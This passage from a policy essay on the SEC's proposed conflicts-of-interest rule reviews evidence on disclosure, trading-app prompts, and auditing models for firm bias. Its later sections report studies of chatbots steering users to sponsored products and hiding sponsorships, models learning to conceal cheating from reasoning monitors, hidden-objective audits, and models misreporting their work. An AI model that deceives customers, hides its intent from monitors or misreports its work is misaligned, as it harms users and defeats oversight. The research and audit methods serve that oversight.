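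Limiting the rule to predictive analytics would, oddly, probably have exempted spreadsheets, where a firm could find the bias by reading a formula and remove it in minutes. The rule would still have covered the most opaque models, for which disclosure is least useful but firms also have the most trouble showing that they have complied.

Clarifying the term "recommendation," as the committee advised, could have brought the alerts under Reg BI without a new rule on technology. If an alert counted as a recommendation, the suggested trade would have had to meet Reg BI's best-interest standard. The broker could still have addressed its interest in trading revenue by disclosing it, so its system could have kept selecting alerts for the trades they produced, as long as each suggestion met that standard.

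Uyeda's dissent also argued that the SEC had a habit of proposing extreme rules and then adopting different ones whose details the public had never fully seen. The SEC had mentioned most of the narrower versions in its questions or its list of alternatives, but Uyeda did not think a passing reference gave the public enough notice. By that standard, the SEC would have needed to issue a new proposal and take comments again before adopting any of them.

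## Whether disclosure protects investors from conflicted software

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe disclosure as the one constant in policies on conflicts of interest. The SEC considered disclosure insufficient for conflicted software. Whether it was right depends on what people do when they learn of a conflict and how much harm the software would otherwise cause them. Psychologists have tested disclosure mainly with human advisers, while regulators and economists have studied the design of trading apps.

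### Advisers who disclose a conflict

The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from laboratory experiments. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people who knew about an adviser's conflict generally did not discount the advice as much as they should have. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate and had a strategic reason to do so, which was to offset the discounting they expected from clients.

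Together, these effects can leave a client worse off. Suppose a client has to guess the value of a jar of coins worth $20, and an adviser earns more if the guess is high. The adviser suggests $24, and the client takes off $1 and guesses $23. If the adviser discloses the incentive and then suggests $28, the client might take off $3 and guess $25. The client is more skeptical after the disclosure, but the guess is now $5 too high instead of $3.

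Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect, as in real markets. The advisers told clients about the values of several coin jars and had an incentive to make one jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, but that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion does little to support the SEC, because competition strong enough to make disclosure unnecessary might also make a stricter rule unnecessary.

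Other experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harmful effects in some of them. They doubt that the favorable results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A real adviser may sincerely believe biased advice, which makes the bias harder for a client to see. Cain also led the original experiments, so this assessment is not neutral, but the objection is reasonable.

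Only some of these findings apply to software. Disclosing a conflict cannot make a program feel less guilty about giving biased advice, but users may still discount that advice too little. Software could also learn to exaggerate without anyone intending it. If a broker trained a notification system to maximize trades, and a disclosure made customers ignore mild prompts, the system would learn to send stronger ones. The coin-jar experiments do not test this.

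### Whether investors understand Form CRS

Brokers and advisers must already give US retail investors Form CRS, a short client relationship summary that describes the firm's services, fees and conflicts of interest. The SEC proposed the form in 2018 and adopted it in 2019 along with Reg BI.

The research organization RAND tested a draft disclosure form for brokers and advisers for the SEC. In its survey of 1,816 people, nearly 90 percent said the form would help them make informed decisions, and 75 percent said it helped them understand key terms and conflicts of interest, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*. But the people RAND interviewed did not seem able to put the form's information together or apply it, which suggests that survey respondents overestimated how well they had understood it.

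Three groups, including investor advocates and financial planners, commissioned a separate test, published as Kleimann Communication Group's *Final Report on Testing of Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Disclosures* (2018). The Consumer Federation of America, one of the sponsors, said the test showed that the draft confused investors and might mislead them.

The industry also criticized the draft. The Investment Adviser Association's *Comments on the Investor Advocate Report Regarding Investor Testing of Proposed Form CRS* called RAND's testing too subjective and limited to show whether the form worked, and asked the SEC to simplify and shorten the form. The association later opposed the 2023 proposal, so its position over the years was roughly that the SEC should improve disclosure before giving up on it.

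The SEC revised the form before adopting it, but that did not solve the problem. In December 2021, after SEC staff had reviewed many of the forms firms used, BenefitsPRO (2021) reported that many were unreadable and full of jargon.

The 2018 tests of Form CRS are good evidence that a standard form can leave investors confused while making them feel informed. They are weaker evidence that no disclosure could work, since poor drafting caused some of the confusion. The tests also took place before the form was in use, so they could not show whether it led anyone to choose a better firm or pay lower fees. Form CRS describes a firm's conflicts in general terms. A notice attached to a particular alert might work better, or customers might dismiss it.

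### How prompts change what investors do

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) reports a randomized experiment on two common features of trading apps. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, ran it for the commission, Ontario's securities regulator. The 2,430 Canadian participants, just over half of whom already had investments, each received $10,000 in simulated money. They could trade six stocks without fees in each of seven simulated weeks. The stocks had invented names, but their prices followed those of real small technology companies. Participants earned up to $1.70 in real money, depending on their final balance.

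A control group used a plain app, a second group received 100 points for every trade, and a third saw a weekly list of the three most traded stocks. Every 1,200 points were worth one cent, so even someone who made every possible trade would have earned less than eight cents from them. The points group still made about seven more trades per person than the control group, which averaged 18.

*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which trading was costly. The 9,140 participants each received a stake worth 50 pence to invest in nine shares and funds over five minutes. After the initial allocation, each trade cost 2 percent of its value. Participants could also earn a penny at a time by transcribing short codes. Because price changes were unpredictable, the best strategy was to invest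 everything at the start, stop trading and transcribe. The experiment compared a plain app with four versions that each added one feature.

The table shows how each feature changed behavior compared with the plain app in the same experiment. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Feature | Experiment | Number of trades | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for each trade | Ontario | Up 39% | No clear change in diversification |
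| List of most traded stocks | Ontario | No clear change | Listed stocks rose from 44% to 50% of the value traded |
| Pop-up notifications about price moves | UK | Up 11% | Share of trades in the riskiest investments rose by 3.5 percentage points, from 36% |
| Points toward a £10 prize draw | UK | Up 12% | Share of trades in the riskiest investments rose by 2 percentage points |
| Leaderboard of top traders | UK | No clear change | Participants bought 6% more shares |
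| Flashing red and green prices | UK | No clear change | Participants looked up key information about 10% less often |

The effects in the UK experiment differed between groups. The leaderboard did increase trading among people with low financial literacy. Among participants under 35, every feature except flashing prices led to riskier final portfolios, although there was no such effect in the full sample.

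Some game-like features can reduce trading. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gamification Revisited* (2024), a follow-up experiment in Ontario, found that participants who saw a leaderboard made 2.5 fewer trades than the control group. A regulator therefore cannot assume that every game-like feature makes people trade more.

Data from real brokers suggest that notifications have similar effects outside experiments. Gathergood and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moss, which found that Robinhood's alerts about price moves of 5 percent increased trading by 25 percent immediately afterward. The Ontario Securities Commission cites another study of broker notifications, in which trades that followed alerts had leverage that was on average 19 percentage points higher than that of other trades. An experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican provides some evidence on the digital confetti that SEC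 staff had wondered about in 2021. Celebratory messages and badges together increased trading volume by 5.2 percent.

There is therefore good evidence that prompts can change behavior, though the size of the effect varies widely. Points increased trading by 39 percent when trades were free and by 12 percent when trades carried a 2 percent fee, and the UK researchers suggest that the fee may explain the difference. In both the Ontario and UK experiments, everyone in a group also saw the same features. A system that learned which message worked best on each customer, the SEC's main worry, might have a larger effect.

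### Whether the change costs investors money

Neither experiment found that the features lowered investment returns. In Ontario, average final balances ranged only from $12,395 to $12,516 across the three groups. The researchers had not expected a difference, since trading was free and the simulation was short. In the UK, each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, but no feature had a clear effect on returns.

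The UK result offers limited reassurance because the experiment was too small to detect the likely size of any harm. Notifications led to about 1.5 extra trades, which implies a loss of 0.15 percentage points if each trade lowers returns by 0.1 points. But luck made returns vary widely, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points. With about 1,800 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 2.6 points or more, some 17 times the implied loss.

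The clearest cost in the UK experiment came from distraction. Participants in the control group completed 15.1 transcriptions on average. Those who saw any of the four features completed between 1.1 and 3.8 fewer and lost a penny for each, or up to about 8 percent of their initial stake. Few investors give up pay for another task when an app distracts them, however, so this is better evidence that the features capture attention than that they damage portfolios.

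Both regulators rely on a 2000 study by Barber and Odean to argue that extra trading is harmful. The study found that the investors who traded most earned lower returns, but its data came from a discount broker's customers between 1991 and 1996, when trading cost much more. Gathergood and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the finding applies to low-commission apps.

In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied the commission-free app Robinhood, using data on how many users held each stock between May 2018 and August 2020. Users tended to buy the same stocks at the same time. Ten stocks accounted for 35 percent of their net buying, compared with 24 percent for retail investors in general.

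Robinhood's "Top Mover" list allowed researchers to test whether the app's design influenced what its users bought. The list showed the 20 stocks whose prices had risen or fallen most that day, among companies worth more than $300 million. That cutoff was arbitrary, so companies just above and just below it should be much alike in other respects. Among stocks with similarly large price moves, buying jumped at $300 million but not at $250 million, where eligibility for the list did not change. This is strong evidence that the list itself attracted buyers.

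The researchers also examined almost 5,000 episodes in which the number of users holding a stock rose sharply in one day. Over the next 20 trading days, these stocks trailed the market by an average of 4.7 percent. In the 45 most extreme cases, where the number of holders rose by at least 750 percent, the average gap was 19.6 percent. The underperformance appeared only among companies worth less than $1 billion.

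Together, these results do not show that the list cost customers 4.7 percent. The cutoff test measured the list's effect on buying, while the losses followed all surges, including any that began on Reddit. About 73 percent of the surges coincided with heavy buying by retail investors generally, so many might have happened without the app. The data also do not show how much each user invested or when they sold.

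The losses may have been small relative to users' portfolios. Someone who put 5 percent of their portfolio into a stock that then lagged the market by 4.7 percent would give up about 0.24 percent of the portfolio's value. Welch, who used the same data, concluded that Robinhood users did not underperform standard benchmarks, and Barber and colleagues found that the users' overall performance was not reliably different from zero. The Ontario Securities Commission also cites a study of two German banks in which prominent lists of top movers did not appear to affect returns, although those customers were 45 years old on average and had nine years of experience.

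The most direct comparison of customers' results is the FCA's *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025), which used seven months of records from several UK trading apps. The records covered more than 176,000 accounts, according to Investment News NZ's *UK regulator digs into digital tricks and traps of online apps*. The median user of an app with five or more engagement features made seven times as many trades as the median user of an app with none or one. After adjusting for age, gender and time on the app, users of the feature-heavy apps were 4.8 percentage points more likely to have lost more than 2 percent of their income for the period.

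But only the feature-heavy apps offered cryptoassets and contracts for difference (bets on price movements, usually leveraged). After the researchers also adjusted for the use of these products, the gap in large losses shrank to 0.8 points, and the gaps in returns were no longer statistically significant. Large losses also did not rise steadily with the number of features, and were least common on the apps with two to four, perhaps because portfolios there were smaller.

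How strongly this suggests the features were harmless depends on why people bought the risky products. If they came to the app for crypto, they might have lost the same money on a plainer app. If prompts led them to crypto, adjusting for crypto removes some of the harm the researchers were looking for from the estimate. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations and makes no causal claim.

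The evidence that this software harms investors is much weaker than the evidence that it influences them. The evidence of harm is strongest for inexperienced customers and for trading in volatile small companies and leveraged products, and it is weak for the average customer of an ordinary investing app.

### Benefits that a simple comparison can miss

Comparing existing customers of different apps leaves out people who would not otherwise have invested. In the first four months of 2021, UK customers opened more than a million accounts with four trading apps, nearly twice as many as they opened with all other retail platforms combined. Barber and colleagues note that even small costs can keep less wealthy households out of the stock market, and that simple, commission-free apps may bring more of them in.

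Suppose an app's features cost each user $20 a year through extra trading, but also attract some people who would otherwise have kept their money in cash. If investing earns each of these newcomers $100 a year more than cash, they gain $80 after the trading loss. The gains and losses balance if one user in five is a newcomer. Above that share, total gains exceed total losses, even if most users lose money.

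Gathergood and colleagues make a similar point in a 2025 study, suggesting that some users of feature-heavy apps might otherwise gamble online, where losses are far greater. But the features that attract customers need not be the ones that make them trade. A broker could keep a simple sign-up process and stop selecting alerts based on how much trading they produce. The proposal made a similar distinction in its exception for new accounts.

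Critics can also point to disclosures that seem to have worked. The Ontario Securities Commission describes a US robo-adviser that shows clients the estimated tax on a withdrawal or a change of allocation before they confirm it. According to the company, clients who saw an estimate of $5 or more were 62 percent less likely to complete a change of allocation. Those clients may have differed from the others in ways the company did not account for, but the effect is large. Barber and colleagues cite research in which displaying expenses prominently led investors to prefer low-fee funds. They conclude that disclosure alone does not ensure good outcomes, and that how a firm displays information can help or hurt investors.

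Both examples gave people a specific cost they could use when choosing. The equivalent for a conflicted ranking of funds might be a notice that the top fund is expected to cost the client $200 a year more than the best alternative. To calculate that number, the firm would have to run its ranking with and without its own revenue as a factor, which is the comparison the SEC wanted firms to make. An effective disclosure could therefore require much of the testing that critics objected to, and a firm that had done the testing could often remove the conflict instead of describing it.

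### Conduct duties as an alternative

Some evidence suggests that a duty to put the customer first can change what firms sell. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied variable annuities, retirement products whose value depends on underlying investments. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling the more expensive ones. The study found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

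In April 2015, the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. Between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. Sales of all variable annuities fell by only 19 percent, from $32 billion to $26 billion, so the mix shifted toward cheaper products. The department issued the final rule in April 2016, after this drop, so firms seem to have changed their behavior because they expected the duty to apply. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018.

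A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but a general fall in demand would not easily explain why sales of expensive annuities fell so much more than sales of the rest. The sales figures also don't show whether people who no longer bought an annuity avoided a bad product or lost advice that would have helped them.

Supporters of the 2023 proposal could cite this result as evidence that conduct duties can address conflicts that matter in practice. Critics could use it to argue for relying on existing conduct duties, since the Labor Department's rule applied to people earning commissions and did not require firms to test software. The study concerns products that brokers recommended, so it provides little evidence about alerts that fall short of a recommendation.

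### A study that could settle the question

The coin-jar experiments tested the effect of disclosure but didn't involve software. In the app experiments, researchers varied the software without disclosing a conflict. A study of whether disclosure protects investors from conflicted software would need to vary both, with customers' real money.

A large broker could test disclosure by randomly assigning its customers to four groups. Two groups would receive notifications from a system that maximizes trades, and two from a system that maximizes customers' predicted returns after costs. In each pair, one group would also see a plain explanation of how the broker profits from trading with every notification. If the broker already uses the trade-maximizing system, the study need not expose anyone to a new risk, and it would take some customers off that system.

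The main outcome should be each customer's return after costs over at least a year, adjusted for risk and measured across all their savings if possible. Counting trades would only confirm what the earlier experiments found. The broker should assign people to groups when they first download the app, and keep track of those who never open an account, to measure the benefits of participation. The researchers should also decide in advance to examine inexperienced customers separately, since an average could hide large losses among a few.

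If returns varied as much as in the UK experiment, the study would need about 13,000 customers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between two groups. It would need about 26,000 in each group to detect whether the notice had closed a gap of that size, and about 570,000 in each to detect a gap of only 0.15 points. Robinhood had 13 million users in May 2020, so the largest brokers could run even a study of that size, but an outside researcher recruiting volunteers could not.

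Assigning individual customers to groups would still miss the harm that can occur when many customers buy the same stock and push up the price for everyone, including people in the other groups. To measure this, the broker could also randomly choose which eligible stocks appear on its lists, then compare the later returns of listed and unlisted stocks.

Brokers have the data and the means to test how their platforms affect customers. The Ontario Securities Commission recommended in 2022 that regulators seek the results of platforms' A/B tests, and its *Gamification Revisited* later urged firms to run such tests on customers' outcomes as well as their behavior.

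If customers of the trade-maximizing system did as well as the others without a notice, the case for the SEC's rule would lose its main factual support, at least for notifications. If they did worse without the notice but equally well with it, disclosure would be enough. If they still did worse after reading every day for a year that the broker profits when they trade, it would be hard to argue that informed consent protects them.

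## Whether a firm can find and remove its own interest in a model

Even if disclosure fails to protect investors, the SEC's alternative would have helped them only if firms could find their own interest in their software and eliminate or neutralize it. The difficulty of doing so depends mainly on how the interest got into the software.

In the simplest case, the firm writes its interest into the model's objective, for example with a formula that gives a fund extra points for the revenue it brings the firm. A model can also learn to favor the firm from training data, such as past recommendations by staff who steered clients into in-house funds. Or the firm can train a model to maximize something that happens to rise and fall with its revenue, such as clicks or trades.

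A firm can look for its own interest in a model through code review, in which staff read the program and its instructions. It can also run an A/B test with and without the suspected factor, or audit the outputs by running many test cases and looking for patterns.

| Where the interest sits | Code review | A/B test with the factor removed | Output audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated term, such as points for revenue | Finds it, if the firm can see the code and instructions | Measures how much it changes the results | Can find the effect, but not the cause |
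| Training data, such as past advice from biased staff | Usually finds nothing, because no line of code mentions the firm's interest | Works only if the firm knows which data to leave out and retrains the model | Can find it, if the test cases resemble real use |
| Target that tracks revenue, such as trades | Finds the target, but the reviewer has to recognize it as a proxy | Needs a substitute target, since the system can't run without one | Shows what the system promotes, but not what it should promote instead |

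### Interests that a firm writes down

*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a chatbot for a food court where restaurants pay to influence the chatbot's suggestions. The system decides how strongly to promote each restaurant by maximizing the advertisers' value plus the user's satisfaction, so anyone who reads that objective can see that it includes the advertisers' interest.

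In a language model, the equivalent of a stated term may be a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before a customer's first message. The SEC expected firms to evaluate customizable technology by examining the choices they made when customizing it, and a firm that writes its own prompt can read it. But the wording of a prompt does not show how much it will affect the model's behavior.

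Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged but did not require each model to favor sponsoring airlines. The model had to choose between recommending a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. A firm that switched between these models could greatly change its customers' results even if it kept the same prompt.

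Wu and colleagues also tested telling the models to act only in the customer's best interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but often did not stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often than before, in many cases over 90 percent of the time. A firm that tried to neutralize a conflict by adding such an instruction could therefore have made it worse, and would have needed a test to find out.

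Removing the instruction to persuade works better. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. In one group, a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8 percent of participants chose one. In another, the only difference was that the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and 61.2 percent did. This A/B test measured the effect of the firm's interest without requiring anyone to understand how the five underlying models worked.

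Customers would be unlikely to detect the bias for the firm. Only 22 percent of the people in the persuasion group reported noticing any. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 15 percent reported noticing bias, and 40.7 percent still chose a sponsored book. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning to the original persuasion condition lowered the share who chose a sponsored book only from 61.2 percent to 55.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

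### Why deleting an input may change nothing

When the interest comes from training data, a firm might try to delete the factor that represents it. This fails if other inputs predict that factor. In the fund-ranking example, suppose the firm's staff used to score funds with the original formula, which gave every house fund an extra 0.3 points for revenue. The firm now trains a model to reproduce those scores.

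If the firm deletes revenue from the inputs and retrains, the model can learn to add the same 0.3 points for the house brand. The house fund returning 5.0 percent then still ranks above the outside fund returning 5.2 percent.

Suppose the firm deletes the brand as well, but 90 percent of house funds and 10 percent of outside funds keep their assets at the same custodian bank. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, and returns are unrelated to brand or bank, funds at that bank had an average bonus of 0.27 points and other funds 0.03. The model therefore adds the difference, 0.24 points, for using the bank. The outside fund's return is only 0.2 points higher, so the house fund still ranks above it if the house fund uses the bank and the outside fund doesn't.

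An A/B test can miss a firm's interest in a model. The SEC suggested that such tests might show no difference in outcomes when a firm leaves out certain data. In the example, models trained with and without revenue would give the same ranking because brand would take revenue's place, and the firm might wrongly conclude that revenue was harmless. The SEC also mentioned leaving out groups of data points, which would help if the firm knew that revenue, brand and bank belonged in one group. A better comparison would be with a model trained to predict investors' returns instead of the staff's scores.

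Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination have long dealt with this problem, because a lender or employer that deletes race or sex from its data may still have inputs that predict them. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) proposes checking how accurately the remaining data predict the deleted trait. The firm in the example could run the same check. After deleting revenue and brand, it would find that it could still identify house funds correctly 90 percent of the time from the custodian bank alone, which would show that the deletion had not worked.

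Language models make proxies harder to remove because they can infer a trait from ordinary conversation. In some requests, Wu and colleagues included details, such as the customer's occupation, that suggested whether the customer was well off. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of the customers who seemed privileged and 49 percent of those who seemed disadvantaged. Removing the income field from a customer's file would not necessarily stop a broker's chatbot from treating rich and poor customers differently.

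Some biases come from a model's original training rather than from the firm that licenses it. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) warns that a model may keep favoring technology stocks even when a financial institution wants to focus on energy. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama leaned toward lower risk by default, while GPT was moderately aggressive. A broker that earned more from riskier portfolios would benefit from the aggressive default even if it never asked for it. The SEC treated cost data that had accidentally gone stale as a conflict when the error favored the firm, but it is less clear whether it would have treated a vendor's default the same way.

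### When the target is the problem

If a broker trains its notification system to maximize trades, someone reviewing the code should find that objective quickly. Deleting inputs won't help much, since the system will use the remaining data to find messages that make customers trade.

The closest parallel from discrimination research is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), in which Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that selected patients for extra medical care. The software did not use race, but it predicted patients' future health costs as a proxy for how sick they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to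 46.5 percent. Having the software predict a measure that included health as well as cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

A broker could likewise train its model to predict customers' returns after costs instead of their trades, but returns are a much weaker training signal. A trade occurs within minutes of an alert, while a return takes months to measure and depends heavily on luck. The broker might be unable to predict which alert would help a given customer. It could then stop using predictions to choose alerts and send only those that customers had asked for, which would eliminate both the conflict and the personalization.

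A firm can also reintroduce a revenue target when it chooses among models. Suppose a broker builds 20 versions of a system that predicts customers' returns, tries each on some of its customers and keeps the version that earns the broker the most. None of the 20 contains revenue in its code or training data, but the broker has still selected for revenue. A reviewer would have to examine why the broker chose that version as well as the software itself.

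### What output audits can show

Firms can query software thousands of times at little cost. Suppose a firm shows a model pairs of equally good funds and randomly labels one fund in each pair as its own. An unbiased model should choose the labeled fund half the time. About 4,900 trials would give the firm an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that chose the labeled fund 52 percent of the time. Studies by Wu et al. and Salvi et al. also assigned sponsorship at random, so that the merits of particular products could not explain their results. Random labels would not reveal a bias toward the firm's real brand learned in training, so the firm would also need to test its actual funds against similar funds from competitors.

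An audit can also estimate how much weight a model gives to the customer's interest and to the company's. Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1 to 20 percent and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and recorded how the models' recommendations changed. They fitted a formula with one weight for the customer's benefit, another for the company's, and a fixed preference for the sponsored flight. Most models responded to the customer's benefit, but their response to the commission was less consistent. Almost all had a moderate to high fixed preference, which may have limited the commission's effect. A firm that tested a model only by changing the commission could find little effect and miss that preference.

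Small mistakes in an audit can hide a large bias. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment on 12 models, using another language model to classify the answers. At first they set the classifier's output limit so low that it reached the limit while still reasoning and returned nothing. As a result, they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7 percent, when the original results implied about 65 percent. This was one of three such errors that each moved a result by tens of percentage points. The researchers caught them because they could compare their results with published numbers, which a broker testing its own chatbot would not have.

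The result also depends on how the user asks. Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that the sponsored flight won 46.9 percent of the time, but only 1.0 percent when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Customers who know to ask for a table benefit, but an auditor who tested the models only with such requests would have cleared models that steered nearly half of the users who asked in the ordinary way.

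General quality checks can miss a firm's interest in a model, so they are a poor substitute for testing for it directly. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling a chatbot to serve ads lowered its scores on some standard tests by only about 2 percent. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a reviewer who checked only those facts would have found nothing wrong.

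In the experiment closest to financial advice, the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials run by Maier and colleagues, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) tested how seven models responded to investors who wanted to buy into suspected frauds. Pressure from the investors led the models to reverse themselves and endorse the investment in only 0.27 percent of cases. But that pressure came from the customer, not from a company with something to sell, so a model could pass the test and still favor its owner's funds.

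Audit results can also go out of date. Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of 45 percent for GPT-4o, whereas they read the earlier results as showing 71 percent. They thought OpenAI had most likely changed the model without changing its name. A firm that licenses a model could therefore miss a material modification unless the vendor reports it or lets the firm stay on a fixed version.

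### Searching for a hidden objective

Audits are hardest when the auditor does not know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective, and three teams found it. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its training data or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. A broker that licenses a model from a large vendor usually has the same limited access.

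Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it would not readily disclose, and gave an AI agent ten guesses per investigation to identify the behavior. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which generated many unfinished texts for the model to complete. On the models hardest to audit, average success across all tools was 22.2 percent. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

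The agent reliably found models that promoted themselves, because the bias appeared in ordinary answers. Through conversation alone, it rarely found models that gave only positive feedback to researchers at one company and treated everyone else normally. A chatbot that pushed options trading only to customers who seemed impulsive would be similarly hard to catch. If one customer in 1,000 triggered the behavior, an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen cases would have a 37 percent chance of including none of them.

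### Whether a model can explain itself

The SEC relied heavily on explainability features for models too complex to check by reading the code, though it asked commenters whether firms could build such features. Whether they can depends on the kind of model.

For a model that scores funds, software can calculate how much each input contributed to the result. In the fund example, it would correctly report that the custodian bank added 0.24 points. But this would reveal the conflict only to someone who knew that most house funds used that bank.

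A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation is another output of the same model and may leave out what influenced the answer. In a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it 98 percent of the time, even though it had favored the sponsor less than most models in the first experiment. A model's statements to the customer about a sponsor are therefore a poor guide to how much the sponsor affects its advice.

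Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can be more revealing. One of Maier and colleagues' errors was to let the classifier see this reasoning. It often mentioned the sponsors, so the classifier counted the sponsorship as disclosed and the measured rate of concealment was only 3 percent. After the researchers removed the reasoning, the average for the open-weight models was 72 percent. The firm's interest was therefore often visible in the reasoning, which the customer would never see. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, similarly found that reading a model's reasoning could catch cheating on programming tasks far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone.

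A firm can easily lose this advantage by penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. When Baker and colleagues penalized a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, it kept cheating but learned to hide its intent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A broker that penalized a chatbot whenever its reasoning mentioned commissions might likewise get explanations that leave out commissions while the advice remains conflicted. The SEC's proposal could have encouraged this mistake, because a firm that knew examiners would read its model's explanations would have had a reason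 to train the model to produce acceptable ones.

A model's reasoning can be uninformative even when nobody has trained it to look clean. *why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum mainly about DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models often misrepresent the work they have done with no sign of planned deception in their reasoning. In a typical example, the model writes in its reasoning only that it will now summarize its work.

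Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations instead of its words. In the *AuditBench* experiments, tools that do this raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with conversation alone.

### What reasonable care would have required

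The proposal required firms to use reasonable care to find harmful conflicts, not to understand every part of a model. It judged a fix by whether the firm's interest still came first. The SEC said that even if explainability features could not show whether a conflict existed, they might show that any conflict did not put the firm first, or that the firm's controls had dealt with it. It also suggested reviewing a technology's past performance for signs that it favored the firm. As the book experiment showed, a firm can compare results in this way without knowing how the model works.

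A firm also has an advantage over the auditors in the hidden-objective experiments, because it knows how it makes money. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is much easier than coming up with the right one among many possibilities. A broker can start with a short list of things its model might favor, such as in-house funds, products that bring revenue-sharing payments, options and margin loans, and test for each directly.

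There is usually little reason to expect a licensed language model to favor a particular broker. Its developer did not train it to increase that broker's revenue, and it has no information about which products pay the broker most unless the broker supplies it or the training data happened to include it. The broker's interest would mostly enter through the prompts it writes, any additional training it does and how it chooses among models, all of which it controls and can record.

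Reasonable care does not require certainty, which answers much of Peirce's objection that a firm could never know it had tested enough. But the SEC also said that firms likely could not comply if they were unable to identify all the conflicts associated with a black-box model. No audit described here could show that a firm had identified every conflict in a large language model. The rule would have been workable for these models only if examiners had applied the reasonable-care standard and treated the SEC's statement as an exaggeration.

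### Which systems could comply now

Firms could use existing methods to bring formulas, spreadsheets and robo-advisers that follow fixed rules into compliance. Staff can read a tool's objective, remove the firm's interest from it and confirm that the ranking changes as expected. Reviewing the large number of such tools would be expensive but would not require new methods.

Statistical models that rank funds or choose portfolios need more work, but compliance looks feasible for them too. A firm can train them to predict investors' returns, check whether the remaining inputs still identify its own products, and compare the model's choices with the best available alternatives. The firm can't prove that no bias remains, but it can estimate how much any remaining bias costs its clients.

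A broker can easily find the conflict in a system that maximizes clicks or trades, and can always remove it by changing the target or switching the system off. The obstacle is commercial, because the conflict also makes the system profitable. Neutralizing the conflict while keeping the target would be much harder, because the broker would have to show that alerts chosen to produce trades left customers no worse off than alerts chosen to benefit them.

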